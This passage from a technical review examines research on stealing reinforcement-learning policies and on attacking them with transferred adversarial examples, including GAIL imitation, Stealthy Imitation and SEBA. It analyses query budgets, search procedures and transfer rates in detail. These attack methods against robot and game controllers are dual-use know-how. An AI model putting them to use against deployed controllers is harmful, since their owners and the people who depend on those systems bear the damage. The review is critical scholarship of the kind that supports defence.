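A few recorded episodes can be enough to copy a policy. Ho and Ermon took about 50 state-action pairs from each episode. On Hopper, where the victim's average score was 3,571, GAIL scored 3,614 with four recordings, while behavioural cloning scored 51. Behavioural cloning reached 3,384 with 25 recordings. However, on a task where a robot arm reaches for a target, behavioural cloning did far better than GAIL with four recordings.

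GAIL doesn't need the true reward or further queries to the victim, but it does need a great deal of practice in the environment or a simulator. Ho and Ermon used 1.5 million steps for Cart-Pole and 25 million for Hopper, which they say is comparable to training the victims from the reward. On a real robot at Hopper's pace, 25 million steps would take more than two days. The published algorithm samples new trajectories from the surrogate in every round, and the survey *Imitation Learning* (2021) describes the same procedure, although Zhuang and colleagues describe GAIL's access requirements differently.

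That is more access than Chen and colleagues' threat model strictly includes, because someone who can switch on a robot and watch it may not be able to control its motors with another policy.

Chen and colleagues' printed formulas for GAIL contain an error. The discriminator's loss trains it to assign a high $D$ to the surrogate's pairs, but the surrogate's loss also rewards pairs with a high $D$. Following the formulas as printed would push the surrogate away from the victim. They took their implementations from earlier work, so the error is probably only in the text.

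### Return and similarity in Cart-Pole

Chen and colleagues tested GAIL surrogates trained with PPO and DQN, and reported results only for Cart-Pole. They repeated the imitation 30 times and plotted the distribution of returns. Surrogates often reached high returns when they used the victim's algorithm, but rarely when they used a different one. In one example with a PPO victim and a PPO surrogate, the first attempt failed and the second matched the victim's return. The paper bases its claim of 100% accuracy on this result.

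The procedure almost guarantees a return ratio of 1, because it measures the surrogate's return after each attempt and repeats the imitation until that return reaches the victim's. The ratio is therefore weak evidence of how well one attempt works. Cart-Pole also caps the return at 200, so every policy that keeps the pole up gets the same score, however it pushes the cart.

By this point the attacker also has 250 shadow policies for Cart-Pole, all with returns above the threshold. Any of these can already balance the pole, so copying the victim is useful only if the attacker wants its particular behaviour.

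The evidence for fidelity is better. To compare two policies, the experimenters drew 100 actions from each in the same states and computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the action frequencies. For PPO, the divergence between surrogate and victim was below 0.05 in 97% of states. For DQN, most states also showed little or no divergence. As a control, a shadow model was trained with the same algorithm but without the victim's actions, and its divergence from the victim was often much larger. The surrogate therefore learned behaviour from the recordings that it would not have acquired from the task and the algorithm alone.

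A threshold of 0.05 is fairly loose for two actions, though. If the victim pushes left half the time in a state and the surrogate does so three quarters of the time, their divergence is 0.049 bits. Chen and colleagues also do not say where the test states came from, which matters because agreement in states the victim normally visits would be less impressive than agreement in states where the pole is about to fall.

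They do not report how many recorded steps the imitation used, so the number of queries it needs cannot be compared with other attacks. They also did not try plain behavioural cloning. In Ho and Ermon's Cart-Pole experiments, behavioural cloning averaged between 169 and 189 out of 200 with four to ten recordings of about 50 pairs each, and it needed no practice in the environment.

### Adversarial examples in Pong

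Chen and colleagues also used surrogates for reconnaissance, this time in Pong. They used the fast gradient sign method, with $\epsilon = 0.15$, to generate 1,000 adversarial examples on each source model, then tried them on victims trained with all five algorithms. The table gives the percentage that succeeded, averaged over three runs.

| Victim | A2C source | PPO source | ACER source | ACKTR source | DQN source |
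|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 62 | 13 | 30 | 9 | 13 |
| PPO | 12 | 16 | 15 | 6 | 6 |
| ACER | 17 | 9 | 62 | 3 | 4 |
| ACKTR | 30 | 22 | 22 | 42 | 15 |
| DQN | 16 | 10 | 12 | 5 | 24 |

The examples succeeded 41% of the time on average when the source and victim used the same algorithm, and 13% otherwise. Matching the algorithm helped a lot against ACER victims but made almost no difference against PPO victims, where an ACER source did almost as well as a PPO source.

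Chen and colleagues conclude that extraction greatly strengthens such attacks, but they compare extracted copies that use the victim's algorithm with shadow models trained from scratch with a different algorithm. The difference in results could therefore come from the copying or from the algorithm. Separating the two effects would require a shadow model trained with the victim's algorithm, which they did not include. They explain the result by saying that policies from one algorithm have similar gradients, but that would apply equally to a policy that never imitated the victim. Beetham and colleagues made a better comparison, between their image surrogate and a separate model trained on the victim's data.

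It is also unclear how the A2C, ACER and ACKTR copies were made, since the paper describes GAIL surrogates only for PPO and DQN. A further experiment, in Cart-Pole, tested whether copying a policy removes its owner's watermark.

### What "no knowledge" left the attacker

Chen and colleagues write that their attacker has "no knowledge about the targeted DRL model". The attacker knows nothing about the network or its training, but does know the task well enough to train hundreds of policies for it.

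| | Behzadan and Hsu | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Visible in the victim's episodes | States, actions, rewards | States, actions |
| Use of the environment | Training the surrogate and the adversary | Training shadow models and surrogates |
| Use of the reward | Part of the surrogate's loss | Training and selecting shadow models, deciding when to stop |
| Victim's algorithm | Unknown and not needed | One of five candidates |
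| Recordings for imitation | 1,000 to 5,000 steps | Not reported |

In both studies, the environment supplies valid states and the recordings show which ones the victim visits, so the attacker does not have to find the input range or the state distribution. Neither study therefore tests this step, which is the hard part of attacking a private controller.

Both attackers could also train a policy without the victim, so it matters how much effort extraction saves. Chen and colleagues estimate that the imitation stage of their attack takes about as much effort as training a new model, and the shadow models add to that. The attacker can reuse the shadow models against other victims in the same task but needs a new set for a different task. The evidence that DQfD saves effort is stronger. In the Atari experiments by Hester and colleagues, a comparable algorithm without demonstrations needed 83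 million steps on average to catch up with DQfD. Behzadan and Hsu did not measure any such saving in Cart-Pole.

### Whether the algorithm has to be identified

The argument for identifying the victim's algorithm is based on Cart-Pole surrogates that failed when trained with a different algorithm. Chen and colleagues give the example of a PPO surrogate that never reaches its victim's return. They describe the victim as trained with ACER in the text but label it DQN in the plot.

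Short training could explain such failures. The published learning curves cover roughly 80,000 steps, spread over several imitation attempts. Ho and Ermon used 1.5 million steps to train one Cart-Pole surrogate from a single recording, and it scored the full 200. Their surrogate and victim were both trained with TRPO, but GAIL's objective uses only the victim's states and actions, not how the victim learned. DQfD learned from human players, who have no reinforcement learning algorithm to identify.

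Behzadan and Hsu's transfer counts also suggest that the attacker's algorithm need not match the victim's. They imitated all three victims with DQfD, a relative of DQN. With 5,000 recorded steps, the DQN victim had only one more transfer per episode than the PPO2 victim. With 1,000 steps, the related algorithm evidently did not make up for the scarce recordings, since the DQN victim had the fewest transfers, 3 compared with 22 for A2C and 75 for PPO2.

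Knowing the algorithm may still help an attacker, for example by making the surrogate's network or gradients more like the victim's. But the classifier's prediction was of limited use even in the study that introduced it, because Chen and colleagues showed imitation results for only two of the five algorithms it can identify. Settling the question would require copying the same victim from the same recordings with several algorithms, and training each surrogate until it stops improving.

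## Experiments that use recordings, simulators or a known reward

Behzadan and Hsu, like Chen and colleagues, gave their attackers both recordings of the victim and an environment to practise in. Other studies give the attacker only one of these, or replace the practice environment with a description of the task. Many train a substitute, meaning any model the attacker uses in place of the victim, whether or not it learned from the victim's answers.

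### Candidate controllers from the reward

Sajid, Shen and Shoukry (2023), in *Model Extraction Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning Based Controllers*, consider an attacker who wants to predict a controller's action in any state. For a tolerance $\psi$ that the attacker chooses, the surrogate has to satisfy

$$\max_{s}\,\lVert \pi_{\hat\theta}(s)-\pi_{\theta^*}(s)\rVert_2 \le \psi$$

where $\theta^*$ stands for the victim's weights and $\hat\theta$ for the surrogate's. Recordings alone can't guarantee this in states that the victim never visited. The attacker therefore also has an estimate $\bar J(\theta)$ of the expected discounted reward $J(\theta)$ that a controller with weights $\theta$ would collect. This takes approximate knowledge of the reward function and the system dynamics, with an error in $\bar J$ of at most a known $\bar m$. The attacker also knows the network's architecture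 and limits on its weights.

The offline phase uses no observations of the victim. It assumes that training ended at a maximum of $J$, where the gradient $g(\theta)$ is zero, and looks for all such points:

1. Take a grid of weight settings with spacing $\eta$. At each one, raise a single weight by $c$ and divide the change in $\bar J$ by $c$, then do the same for every other weight. This gives a rough gradient $\tilde g$.
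2. Fit a smooth function $\hat g$ to these values by kernel regression, which predicts the gradient at a new point from its similarity to the sampled points.
3. Use a constraint solver to find weights at which every component $\hat g_j$ lies within its error bound $e_j$ of zero.
4. Repeat the search, each time requiring a distance of at least $b$ from all earlier solutions, until the solver finds no more.

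The error bound is

$$|g_j(\theta)-\hat g_j(\theta)| \le e_j = cL_{g_j}+\frac{2\bar m}{c}+\zeta_j+\eta\,(L_{\hat g_j}+L_{\tilde g_j})$$

Each $L$ is an upper limit on how fast the function in its subscript changes with the weights, and $\zeta_j$ is the largest misfit at the grid points. A smaller step $c$ approximates the slope more closely but magnifies errors in $\bar J$. The experiments use $c = 0.05$, so an error limit of 0.01 in $\bar J$ adds $2 \times 0.01/0.05 = 0.4$ to the bound. With a larger bound, more wrong candidates pass.

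Since the true gradient at $\theta^*$ is zero, $\hat g(\theta^*)$ lies within the bound, and a complete search must return at least one candidate within $b$ of $\theta^*$. Let $G$ be the most the controller's output can change per unit change in its weights. If $b \le \psi/G$, that candidate's output differs from the victim's by at most $\psi$ in every state.

The attacker does not yet know which candidate is the good one. In the online phase, they watch the victim and discard every candidate whose action differs from the victim's by more than $\psi$ in any observed state, a test the good candidate always passes.

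Sajid and colleagues tried the method in simulation on two victim controllers trained with PPO. One balances a pendulum upright, and the other drives a car out of a valley.

| | Pendulum | Mountain car |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance $\psi$ | 0.04 | 0.55 |
| Minimum distance $b$ between candidates | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| Candidates after the offline phase | 2,047 | 9,136 |
| Candidates within $b$ of the victim's weights | 5 | 7 |
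| Observed steps in each run | 150 | 150 |
| Candidates left, average of 25 runs (range) | 4.24 (1–13) | 6.13 (2–23) |
| Largest error of the best candidate in one run | 0.037 | 0.463 |

The attack can use so few observations because most of the work happens in the offline phase, and choosing one of 2,047 candidates takes only 11 bits of information. Even so, 150 steps usually left several candidates. In one mountain car run, three survived, and one of these matched the victim along the recorded path but exceeded the tolerance elsewhere. The tolerance was also loose, since an error of 0.55 is more than a quarter of the standard mountain car task's action range of −1 to 1. Sajid and colleagues report no returns, so it is unclear how well the surviving candidates control either system.

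The method is unlikely to scale to larger networks. The mountain car network has 13 units per layer, so it would have 53 weights even with a single hidden layer. A grid with two values per weight would contain about $9 \times 10^{15}$ points. A Hopper policy with two hidden layers of 256 units has about 70,000 weights. Sajid and colleagues don't report how many points they sampled, and they estimated $G$ and the $L$ constants from data, so the guarantee may not cover their own experiments. The guarantee also fails if the victim's owner stopped training before the gradient reached zero.

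An attacker with this much knowledge could train a working controller without the victim, so the method is useful mainly for predicting this victim's actions.

### Policies trained in the victim's environment

An attacker who has the environment can also train ordinary policies in it and hope that whatever misleads them will mislead the victim. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* without any recordings or queries. They trained policies on the Atari games Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders with DQN, TRPO and A3C, an asynchronous relative of A2C. For each game and algorithm, they trained five policies from different random weights and kept up to three of the best. They then used one policy's gradients to alter images and showed the altered images to another policy.

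The attacker knows the victim's architecture in both variants, but knows its algorithm and training settings in only one. The altered images lowered the victim's return most when they were made using the victim's own network, less when they were made using another policy trained with the same algorithm, and least when that policy was trained with a different algorithm. Even in the last case, the images lowered the return considerably in most games, especially when the alterations were larger.

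A shared algorithm helped even though none of these substitutes had copied anything, so part of the advantage that Chen and colleagues credited to extraction in Pong probably came from the algorithm.

### Predicting actions from recordings

In *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information* (Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2019), the attacker has 500 recorded episodes of the victim, but no access to the environment and no knowledge of the victim's network or training. The substitute is a sequence-to-sequence model, a type of network common in machine translation. Its inputs are the victim's recent states and actions and the current state, and it predicts either the next action or the next ten. The table gives its accuracy in per cent on held-out recordings of DQN victims.

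| Game | Next action | Next ten actions |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | 93 | 83 |
| Space Invaders | 86 | 82 |
| Pong | 97 | 97 |

These figures are hard to judge without a simple baseline, such as always repeating the last action. The model takes the victim's past actions as input, so it may partly be predicting patterns in the action sequence rather than the victim's responses to the state. Zhao and colleagues never ran the model in the environment, so there is no return ratio either.

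Zhao and colleagues used the model to alter the victim's observations. In Cart-Pole, the alterations changed the victim's action more often than random noise of the same size did. But they didn't lower the score much more than noise did in any of the three games. Zhao and colleagues concluded that earlier studies should have used random noise as a baseline. They also saw their attacks weaken as an episode went on, and suspected that the victim was reaching states missing from the recordings.

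Inkawhich, Chen and Li (2019), in *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also found that small random noise badly affected ordinary Atari policies, so they trained their victims on noisy images before attacking them. Their attacker eavesdrops on the victim and cannot use the environment. Against the hardened victims, substitutes trained to predict the victim's actions did about as much damage as policies trained in the environment. The recordings therefore helped the attacker do damage that random noise could not.

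They used far more recordings than Zhao and colleagues. They collected 100,000 steps at a time, trained on each set for 30 passes in batches of 64, and repeated this for up to 2.5 million training iterations. If an iteration is one batch, they recorded up to about 5.3 million steps.

### Why the substitute need not match the victim's return

Inkawhich and colleagues also tried substitutes that could not play the games. One estimated future reward, and another learned only from the stream of images to predict the next frame. Images altered with the frame predictor's gradients still lowered the victims' scores. They were generally less effective than images made with action predictors, but roughly matched them in Breakout, where the next frame depends almost entirely on the victim's actions.

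The mathematics of the fast gradient sign method explains why this is possible. The method uses only the sign of each component of the substitute's gradient. Let $\ell_i$ be the derivative of the victim's loss with respect to input $i$, and $\hat\ell_i$ the derivative of the substitute's loss. For a small alteration of size $\epsilon$, the victim's loss changes by about

$$\epsilon\sum_i \mathrm{sign}(\hat\ell_i)\,\ell_i = (2q-1)\,\epsilon\sum_i|\ell_i|$$

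Here $q$ is the share of $\sum_i|\ell_i|$ that comes from inputs where the two signs agree. With $q = 0.6$, the alteration has 20% of the maximum possible effect. An Atari policy that receives four frames of 84 by 84 pixels has 28,224 inputs. If their derivatives are similar in size, random signs typically achieve $1/\sqrt{28{,}224}$, or about 0.6%, of the maximum. A substitute that predicts each sign only slightly better than chance can therefore be more than 30 times as effective as random signs.

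In Cart-Pole, which has four inputs, random signs typically achieve half of the maximum in one direction or the other. This may be one reason noise did so well there. It can't explain the result in Pong, which is more likely due to the policy's sensitivity to any noise.

The effect of a surrogate's errors also depends on whether the surrogate controls the agent. If it replaces the victim, its mistakes affect the states it faces later. If it is only used to alter observations, the victim stays in control, and a wrong prediction usually wastes one alteration. Suppose a Cart-Pole surrogate picks the wrong action in 7% of states and every wrong push drops the pole. As a policy it would last about 14 steps on average, but it would still predict the victim's action correctly in 93% of the states on the victim's path. So successful adversarial examples are not evidence that the attacker could reproduce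 the victim's return.

### Substitutes in recent attacks

More recent attacks build substitutes mainly to lower the victim's return. *SEBA* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) attacks policies that control simulated robots from camera images. Its substitute estimates the reward the victim will collect when it receives altered images, and a generator learns to alter the images to lower this estimate. The attacker sees the rewards and uses 800,000 victim queries and 160,000 environment steps. A learned world model, which predicts the next image and reward, provides additional training; without it, the attack took 800,000 environment steps.

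On a task where a one-legged robot has to stand, the attack cut the victim's return from 850 to 1.25. The substitute had to be accurate on the images the attack would produce. On a walking task, the victim's return under attack was 36, but it was 118 when the researchers trained the substitute on unaltered images instead.

Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou study teams of cooperating policies in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025). As a baseline, they train an imitation surrogate on the team's observations and actions from 5,000 environment steps. Their own attacks do not use recorded actions. One learns to predict each team member's observation from the others', then alters the observations to make these predictions fail. Another adds a fixed pattern to the observations without reading them, although the attacker still knows their dimensions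 and numerical bounds. In six of ten food-gathering tasks, at least one of these two attacks matched or beat the imitation surrogate, so the attacker did not need recorded actions to do damage in those tasks.

*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains a generator that takes its earlier alterations into account when it makes the next one. The generator learns from 40,000 trajectories. In the tests without access to the victim's internals, these trajectories come from attacks on the attacker's own substitute policies rather than from recordings of the victim. The substitutes are trained with A2C, ACER or ACKTR, so the attacker needs the environment. In these tests, the attack lowered a DQN victim's score in Breakout from 356 to 28, compared with 7 when the attacker had full access to the victim. Simpler attacks sometimes barely transferred.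 In Pong, the fast gradient sign method lowered a DQN victim's score only from 19.8 to 18.4, a much smaller drop than the transfer results of Huang and colleagues (2017) would suggest.

The table compares what each attacker uses to prepare.

| Study | Data from the victim | Environment | Reward | What the substitute predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sajid and colleagues | 150 states and actions | Approximate dynamics | Approximately known | Actions |
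| Huang and colleagues (2017) | None | Yes | Yes | Actions |
| Zhao and colleagues | 500 episodes | No | No | Actions |
| Inkawhich and colleagues | States, with or without actions and rewards | No | In some variants | Actions, future reward or next frame |
| SEBA | 800,000 queries | 160,000 steps | Yes | Future reward |
| Andam and colleagues, imitation baseline | Observations and actions from 5,000 steps | No | No | Actions |
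| He and colleagues, without the victim's internals | None | Yes | Yes | Actions |

During preparation, only the SEBA attacker sends the victim inputs it has constructed itself. Each input starts as an image from the environment or the world model, and the attacker knows that every pixel value must stay between 0 and 1.

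## Experiments without the environment or the input range

In the attacks on policies described so far, the attacker could get valid states from recordings, a simulator or an approximate model of the task. Zhuang and colleagues developed Stealthy Imitation for an attacker who has none of these and does not know which input values are valid. They present it as the first attack to steal policies under such conditions. The attacker sends made-up states, uses the returned actions to work out where the victim's real states lie, and then trains the final copy.

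### What the attacker lacks and what remains

The attacker cannot run the environment, see the reward or watch the victim at work. Nor does the attacker know the training algorithm, or what the inputs measure and in which units. That still leaves a good deal:

- The victim answers any list of numbers of the right length, in any order. The attacker knows the length, which is 11 for Hopper.
- Each answer is the victim's exact mean action, with no added noise or rounding.
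- The attacker knows that every component of an action lies between −1 and 1. The surrogate's last layer is built around this interval, and one step of the search depends on it.
- The budget is up to 50 million queries, and in the main experiments nobody limits or inspects them.

Besides policies that act on images, Zhuang and colleagues exclude tasks in which the current input contains too little information to choose an action. Policies for such tasks often keep a memory of earlier inputs, so an attacker could no longer assume that each answer depends only on the state queried and not on earlier queries.

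### The search for the victim's states

The attacker describes the victim's states by a normal distribution with a separate mean and standard deviation for each input, and treats the inputs as independent. For Hopper that makes 22 numbers to find. The search starts with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every input and repeats five steps:

1. Draw states from the current distribution and query the victim with them. A round takes 100,000 queries, or proportionally more if the average standard deviation is above 1.
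2. Train a new network, the evaluator, on a fixed number of the answers and measure its error on held-out ones. If this is the highest error so far, save the distribution and its data.
3. Train the surrogate on the answers by behavioural cloning, continuing from the previous round.
4. Draw more states from the same distribution and record the surrogate's actions. Train a discriminator to tell the surrogate's state-action pairs from the victim's.
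5. Give each queried state a weight that is larger the more clearly the discriminator recognises the victim's action. Compute the weighted mean and variance of each input, and use them in the next round.

When the search budget runs out, the attacker draws the remaining queries, about a million, from the saved distribution, which was the hardest to imitate. The attacker then trains a new surrogate from scratch on these and the saved data. With a total budget of 50 million queries, the search can run for at most about 490 rounds, and only around 2% of the queries are used to train the final surrogate.

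The discriminator and its loss come from generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). Zhuang and colleagues call it a reward model, although it has nothing to do with the reward of the task. Let $R(s,a)$ be its estimate of the probability that a pair came from the surrogate. The weight of a queried state, with the updates that follow from it, is

$$w_i=-\log R(s_i,\pi_v(s_i)),\qquad \mu'=\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad \sigma'^2=\frac{\sum_i w_i (s_i-\mu')^2}{\sum_i w_i}$$

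Suppose a round contains just four states, in which one input has the values 0, 1, 2 and 3. The discriminator thinks the victim's actions in these states came from the surrogate with probabilities 0.90, 0.82, 0.50 and 0.37. The weights are then about 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 1.0, which sum to 2. The new mean is $(0.2 + 1.4 + 3.0)/2 = 2.3$, compared with 1.5 without weights. The new variance is

$$\frac{0.1\times 2.3^2+0.2\times 1.3^2+0.7\times 0.3^2+1.0\times 0.7^2}{2}=0.71$$

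instead of 1.25. The next round therefore draws this input from around 2.3 with a standard deviation of 0.84, closer to the states where the surrogate's imitation was worst. The spread can also grow. With weights of 1.0 on the two outer states and 0.1 on the two inner ones, the mean would stay at 1.5 and the variance would rise to 2.07. If the discriminator could not tell the policies apart at all, every probability would be 0.5, every weight would be equal, and the distribution would stay where it was.

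GAIL's discriminator can also identify the surrogate from the states the surrogate reaches. In Stealthy Imitation, the victim's and surrogate's states come from the same distribution, and only the actions differ.

The method would break down with a perfect discriminator. Both policies are deterministic when queried, so a perfect discriminator could tell a torque of 0.500 from the victim and 0.501 from the surrogate apart with certainty, and it would give an enormous weight to every state in which the actions differ at all. The weights are useful because the discriminator is a small network with little training, which detects only the larger or more regular differences. How long it trains in each round could therefore matter a lot, but the paper gives 100 steps in the main text and 400 in the appendix.

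Before training the discriminator, the attacker discards every pair in which some component of the action is exactly −1 or 1. The victim's last layer applies the hyperbolic tangent, which in 32-bit arithmetic rounds to exactly 1 once its argument exceeds about 9. Zhuang and colleagues argue that such actions may reflect the function's limits more than the victim's usual decisions. This filter might weaken the attack on a controller that routinely runs its motors at full power, because it could discard normal states along with strange ones.

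They tested these choices by removing four parts of the method, one at a time:

- Without the discriminator, the attacker weighted each state by the surrogate's error in it. The search then approached the victim's distribution less efficiently.
- When the evaluator's training set grew with the spread of the distribution, the attacker chose a worse distribution at the end. More data lowers the error, so errors from different rounds were no longer comparable.
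- When the extreme actions stayed in, the search became less stable.
- When the surrogate's training set did not grow with the spread, the distribution drifted in Hopper and the return ratio fell sharply. A wide distribution needs more data to cover it, and a surrogate with too little makes errors that have nothing to do with where the victim's states are.

### Are policies hardest to imitate on their own states?

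The whole search depends on the hypothesis that the victim's responses become more complex, and so harder to imitate, as the queries approach its state distribution. This is plausible because reinforcement learning rewards a policy for distinguishing between the states it encounters, where a few degrees of tilt may call for a different torque. Far from those states, the network extrapolates and often returns a torque close to the limit, which is easy to copy.

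Zhuang and colleagues tested the hypothesis on three simulated MuJoCo robots (Hopper, Walker2D and HalfCheetah). For each robot, they first ran the victim for a million steps and computed the mean $\mu^*$ and standard deviation $\sigma^*$ of every input. They then generated 600 query distributions. Each kept the true standard deviations but shifted every mean up or down by a random amount between 0 and 4 standard deviations. They sent the victim 100,000 queries from each distribution, trained a surrogate on the answers for one pass and measured its error.

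As the measure of distance they used the KL divergence of the query distribution from the victim's. For one input with a normal distribution on both sides, it is

$$D=\ln\frac{\sigma}{\sigma^*}+\frac{\sigma^{*2}+(\mu^*-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}-\frac12$$

When the standard deviations are equal, the divergence reduces to half the square of the shift, measured in standard deviations. A shift of 2 gives a divergence of 2, and a shift of 4 gives 8. The paper's divergences are evidently averages over the inputs, since it reports 4.5 for a shift of 3 in every input.

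The victims were harder to imitate when the queries were centred near their own states. Spearman's rank correlation between divergence and error was −0.84 for Hopper, −0.78 for Walker2D and −0.81 for HalfCheetah, where −1 would mean that a smaller divergence always came with a larger error.

The test is easier than the attacker's search, though, because it starts with the correct standard deviations, which an attacker would also have to find. A distribution that is too wide covers more varied states and might well be harder for a surrogate to learn than the true one. The rule of choosing the highest error would then favour distributions that are too wide. The experiment never varies the width, so it cannot show whether this happens.

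The 600 distributions also probably include few that are nearly right. Zhuang and colleagues give the range of divergences as roughly 0 to 8, but if the shifts of the 11 Hopper inputs are independent, their average divergence will mostly lie between 1 and 4. Late in a successful search, the attacker has to choose among distributions that are all nearly right, and a correlation over much larger distances is weak evidence about how well the error can be used to rank them.

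The attacks themselves are better evidence, since they started with both the wrong means and the wrong standard deviations. Over a full run, the divergence fell by 83% in Hopper and Walker2D and by 75% in HalfCheetah. So the search moves towards the victim's states, at least for these three robots.

All three are moving machines that need constant correction. A controller that holds a temperature or a pressure steady may instead keep its output nearly constant in normal operation and respond in more complicated ways only after a disturbance. If so, it would be easiest to imitate on its usual states, and the search would lead away from them. The MuJoCo experiments don't include such a controller, although Zhuang and colleagues mention cooling systems among the uses that give attackers a reason to steal a policy.

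### Results in Hopper, Walker2D and HalfCheetah

The table shows the results after 50 million queries. Each return ratio in the main results is an average over eight episodes from random starting states. The last column shows averages over five repetitions of the attack with different random seeds.

| Task | Fall in divergence | Return ratio, main results | Return ratio, mean of five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
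| Hopper | 83% | 98% | about 97% |
| Walker2D | 83% | 101% | about 97% |
| HalfCheetah | 75% | 47% | 64% |

Hopper needed far fewer queries. The surrogate already reached 97% after 5 million, which would take about 11 hours at the robot's normal pace.

The results are weakest on HalfCheetah, where the states lie further from the starting guess and the search removed a smaller share of the divergence. The lower return could be due to training the surrogate on the wrong states, or to a task in which small errors reduce the return more, and the experiments don't show which. The difference between 47% and 64% also shows how much one run can vary. The experimenters could handle this variation with five repetitions, but an attacker without the environment cannot measure returns, and so cannot tell whether a given run produced a good copy. The evaluator's error doesn't help, because it ranks distributions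 and does not measure how the surrogate would perform.

Zhuang and colleagues report the divergence and the return ratio, but not how closely the surrogate's actions match the victim's on the victim's own states. The experiments therefore support the use of Stealthy Imitation for theft, but leave open whether its surrogates are faithful enough to prepare adversarial examples. Transfer experiments like those of Behzadan and Hsu or Inkawhich and colleagues could test this.

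### How far random queries get

In the simplest comparison, Zhuang and colleagues tested an attacker who doesn't search for the input range. They drew all the queries from a fixed normal distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 1, 10 or 100, and trained a surrogate on the answers. With 5 million queries in Hopper, a standard deviation of 10 gave the best return ratio of the three, 70%, but this soon dropped below 25% as the number of queries grew. A standard deviation of 1 did well in Hopper at 35 million queries, but not reliably at other budgets. Stealthy Imitation did much better than these baselines overall because of where its queries fell, although its final surrogate trained on a small fraction of the data that they used at the larger budgets.

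Random queries probably work in Hopper because it has only 11 inputs, most of them on a scale close to the attacker's first guess. When Papernot and colleagues queried a digit classifier with noise, their surrogates learned nothing, even though the pixel range was known, but a digit image has hundreds of pixels. In the recordings of a strong Hopper policy described at the start, the torso's height, angle and forward speed and the foot's angular velocity have means between −0.11 and 2.61, all within three standard deviations of the attacker's first guess. Only about 4% of the draws from that guess describe a robot that is still upright, but out of 35 million draws that is 1.4 million, more than the reserved queries on which Stealthy Imitation trains its final surrogate.

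The Hopper results therefore mainly show that the search makes extraction more efficient and reliable. Hopper is a poor test of whether the search can find states that random queries would miss. Walker2D and HalfCheetah are harder, and HalfCheetah, where the divergence started high, comes closest to the situation the attack is meant for.

An attacker who can watch the victim needs far fewer answers from it. In Ho and Ermon's Hopper experiments, behavioural cloning reached 95% of the victim's score with about 1,250 recorded answers. Stealthy Imitation used 5 million, about 4,000 times as many, to reach 97%. The two victims are different policies, so this factor is only a rough indication of how many more answers an attacker needs when it does not know the state distribution.

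### Why the adapted DFME failed

Zhuang and colleagues also adapted DFME, a data-free attack on image classifiers that trains a generator to produce inputs the surrogate gets wrong. They replaced the generator's convolutional layers with fully connected ones, and its final hyperbolic tangent, which fixes the input range, with batch normalisation. Batch normalisation rescales each output to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over a batch, then multiplies it by a learned factor and adds a learned offset. The generator can therefore reach any range, and a different one for each input.

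The adapted DFME attack failed to copy the three MuJoCo victims. Stealthy Imitation attributes this to DFME's search for individual inputs on which victim and surrogate disagree. When nothing constrains the generator, the number of such inputs is almost endless, and the surrogate can keep correcting its errors on them without ever getting near the states that matter. The paper's method moves a whole region and samples all of it, so it explores more widely with the same number of queries.

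This explanation seems right, and it fits what Fang and colleagues saw when their generator drifted towards abnormal images. Torques lie between −1 and 1, which limits the disagreement to 2 per joint, so the generator gains nothing from increasingly extreme inputs. But a robot lying on its back can produce as large a disagreement as one in mid-hop. Bad gradient estimates are a less likely cause. With only 11 inputs, DFME's estimate from a single random direction would have an average cosine of about 0.25 with the true gradient, far better than for images.

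The failure doesn't rule out other generators. One that is penalised for leaving the region where the victim responds in complex ways might do better, and it wouldn't be limited to a normal distribution.

### The robot-arm experiments

A second set of victims came from Hugging Face, where independent contributors had published policies for the Franka Emika Panda, a robot arm. The arm was simulated, like the robots in the other experiments, although Zhuang and colleagues describe these as real-world robot policies, and Zhuang refers in the conclusion of the dissertation to validation "across industrial control and robotic systems". These victims add some independence from the researchers' own training, and a different algorithm, truncated quantile critics (TQC) instead of soft actor-critic (SAC). The two algorithms are not very different, as TQC is a modification of SAC.

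For these tasks, a starting guess with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 was already so close to the victims' states that the search had almost nothing to improve. The researchers therefore started farther away, from a normal distribution with mean $\mu^*+3\sigma^*$ and standard deviation $\sigma^*$, which gives a divergence of 4.5.

No attacker could start the search there, because both numbers come from measuring the victim in its environment. More importantly, this start reveals the scale of every input, and not knowing the scale is what makes a vector of unlabelled sensor readings hard to query. The search only had to shift the means, and for each input about 16% of the first draws already fell within two standard deviations of the true mean. An attacker who kept the default guess would also hardly have needed a search. The experiments show that the method can undo a large shift, but they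 don't test whether it can find an unknown scale.

With 10 million queries, including one million reserved for the final surrogate, the return ratio was about 100% in PandaReach, where the arm moves to a target point, and about 70% in PandaPickAndPlace. Reserving 3 million queries improved the PandaPickAndPlace result. In PandaSlide, where the arm must send an object sliding towards a target, the ratio was only about 21%, even though the divergence had fallen by 77%. Stealthy Imitation clearly outperformed the adapted DFME in two of the three tasks.

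A 77% fall from 4.5 leaves a divergence of about 1. If the scales are right, this is equivalent to an error of 1.4 standard deviations in every mean, so the estimate was still fairly inaccurate. But Zhuang and colleagues attribute the result mainly to the task. The arm acts at the beginning of the episode and then waits for the object to arrive, so its action makes no difference in most of the states the victim meets. A surrogate trained on these states in proportion to their frequency mostly learns to wait.

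Even a perfect estimate of the state distribution would not solve the problem. When a few decisions determine the return, how often a state occurs is a poor guide to its importance, and an attacker who does not know the task cannot tell which decisions matter. For the same reason, a low average error can hide a fatal mistake at the first step of an episode.

### How much the first guess matters

A normal distribution with independent inputs is a crude description of a moving robot. Zhuang and colleagues found that the inputs in the real states of the MuJoCo tasks are strongly correlated and that many are far from normally distributed. Many of the attacker's queries must therefore combine joint angles and speeds that never occur together. Zhuang and colleagues also tried a normal distribution with correlations, but it did worse, which they attributed to its larger number of parameters (77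 instead of 22 for Hopper).

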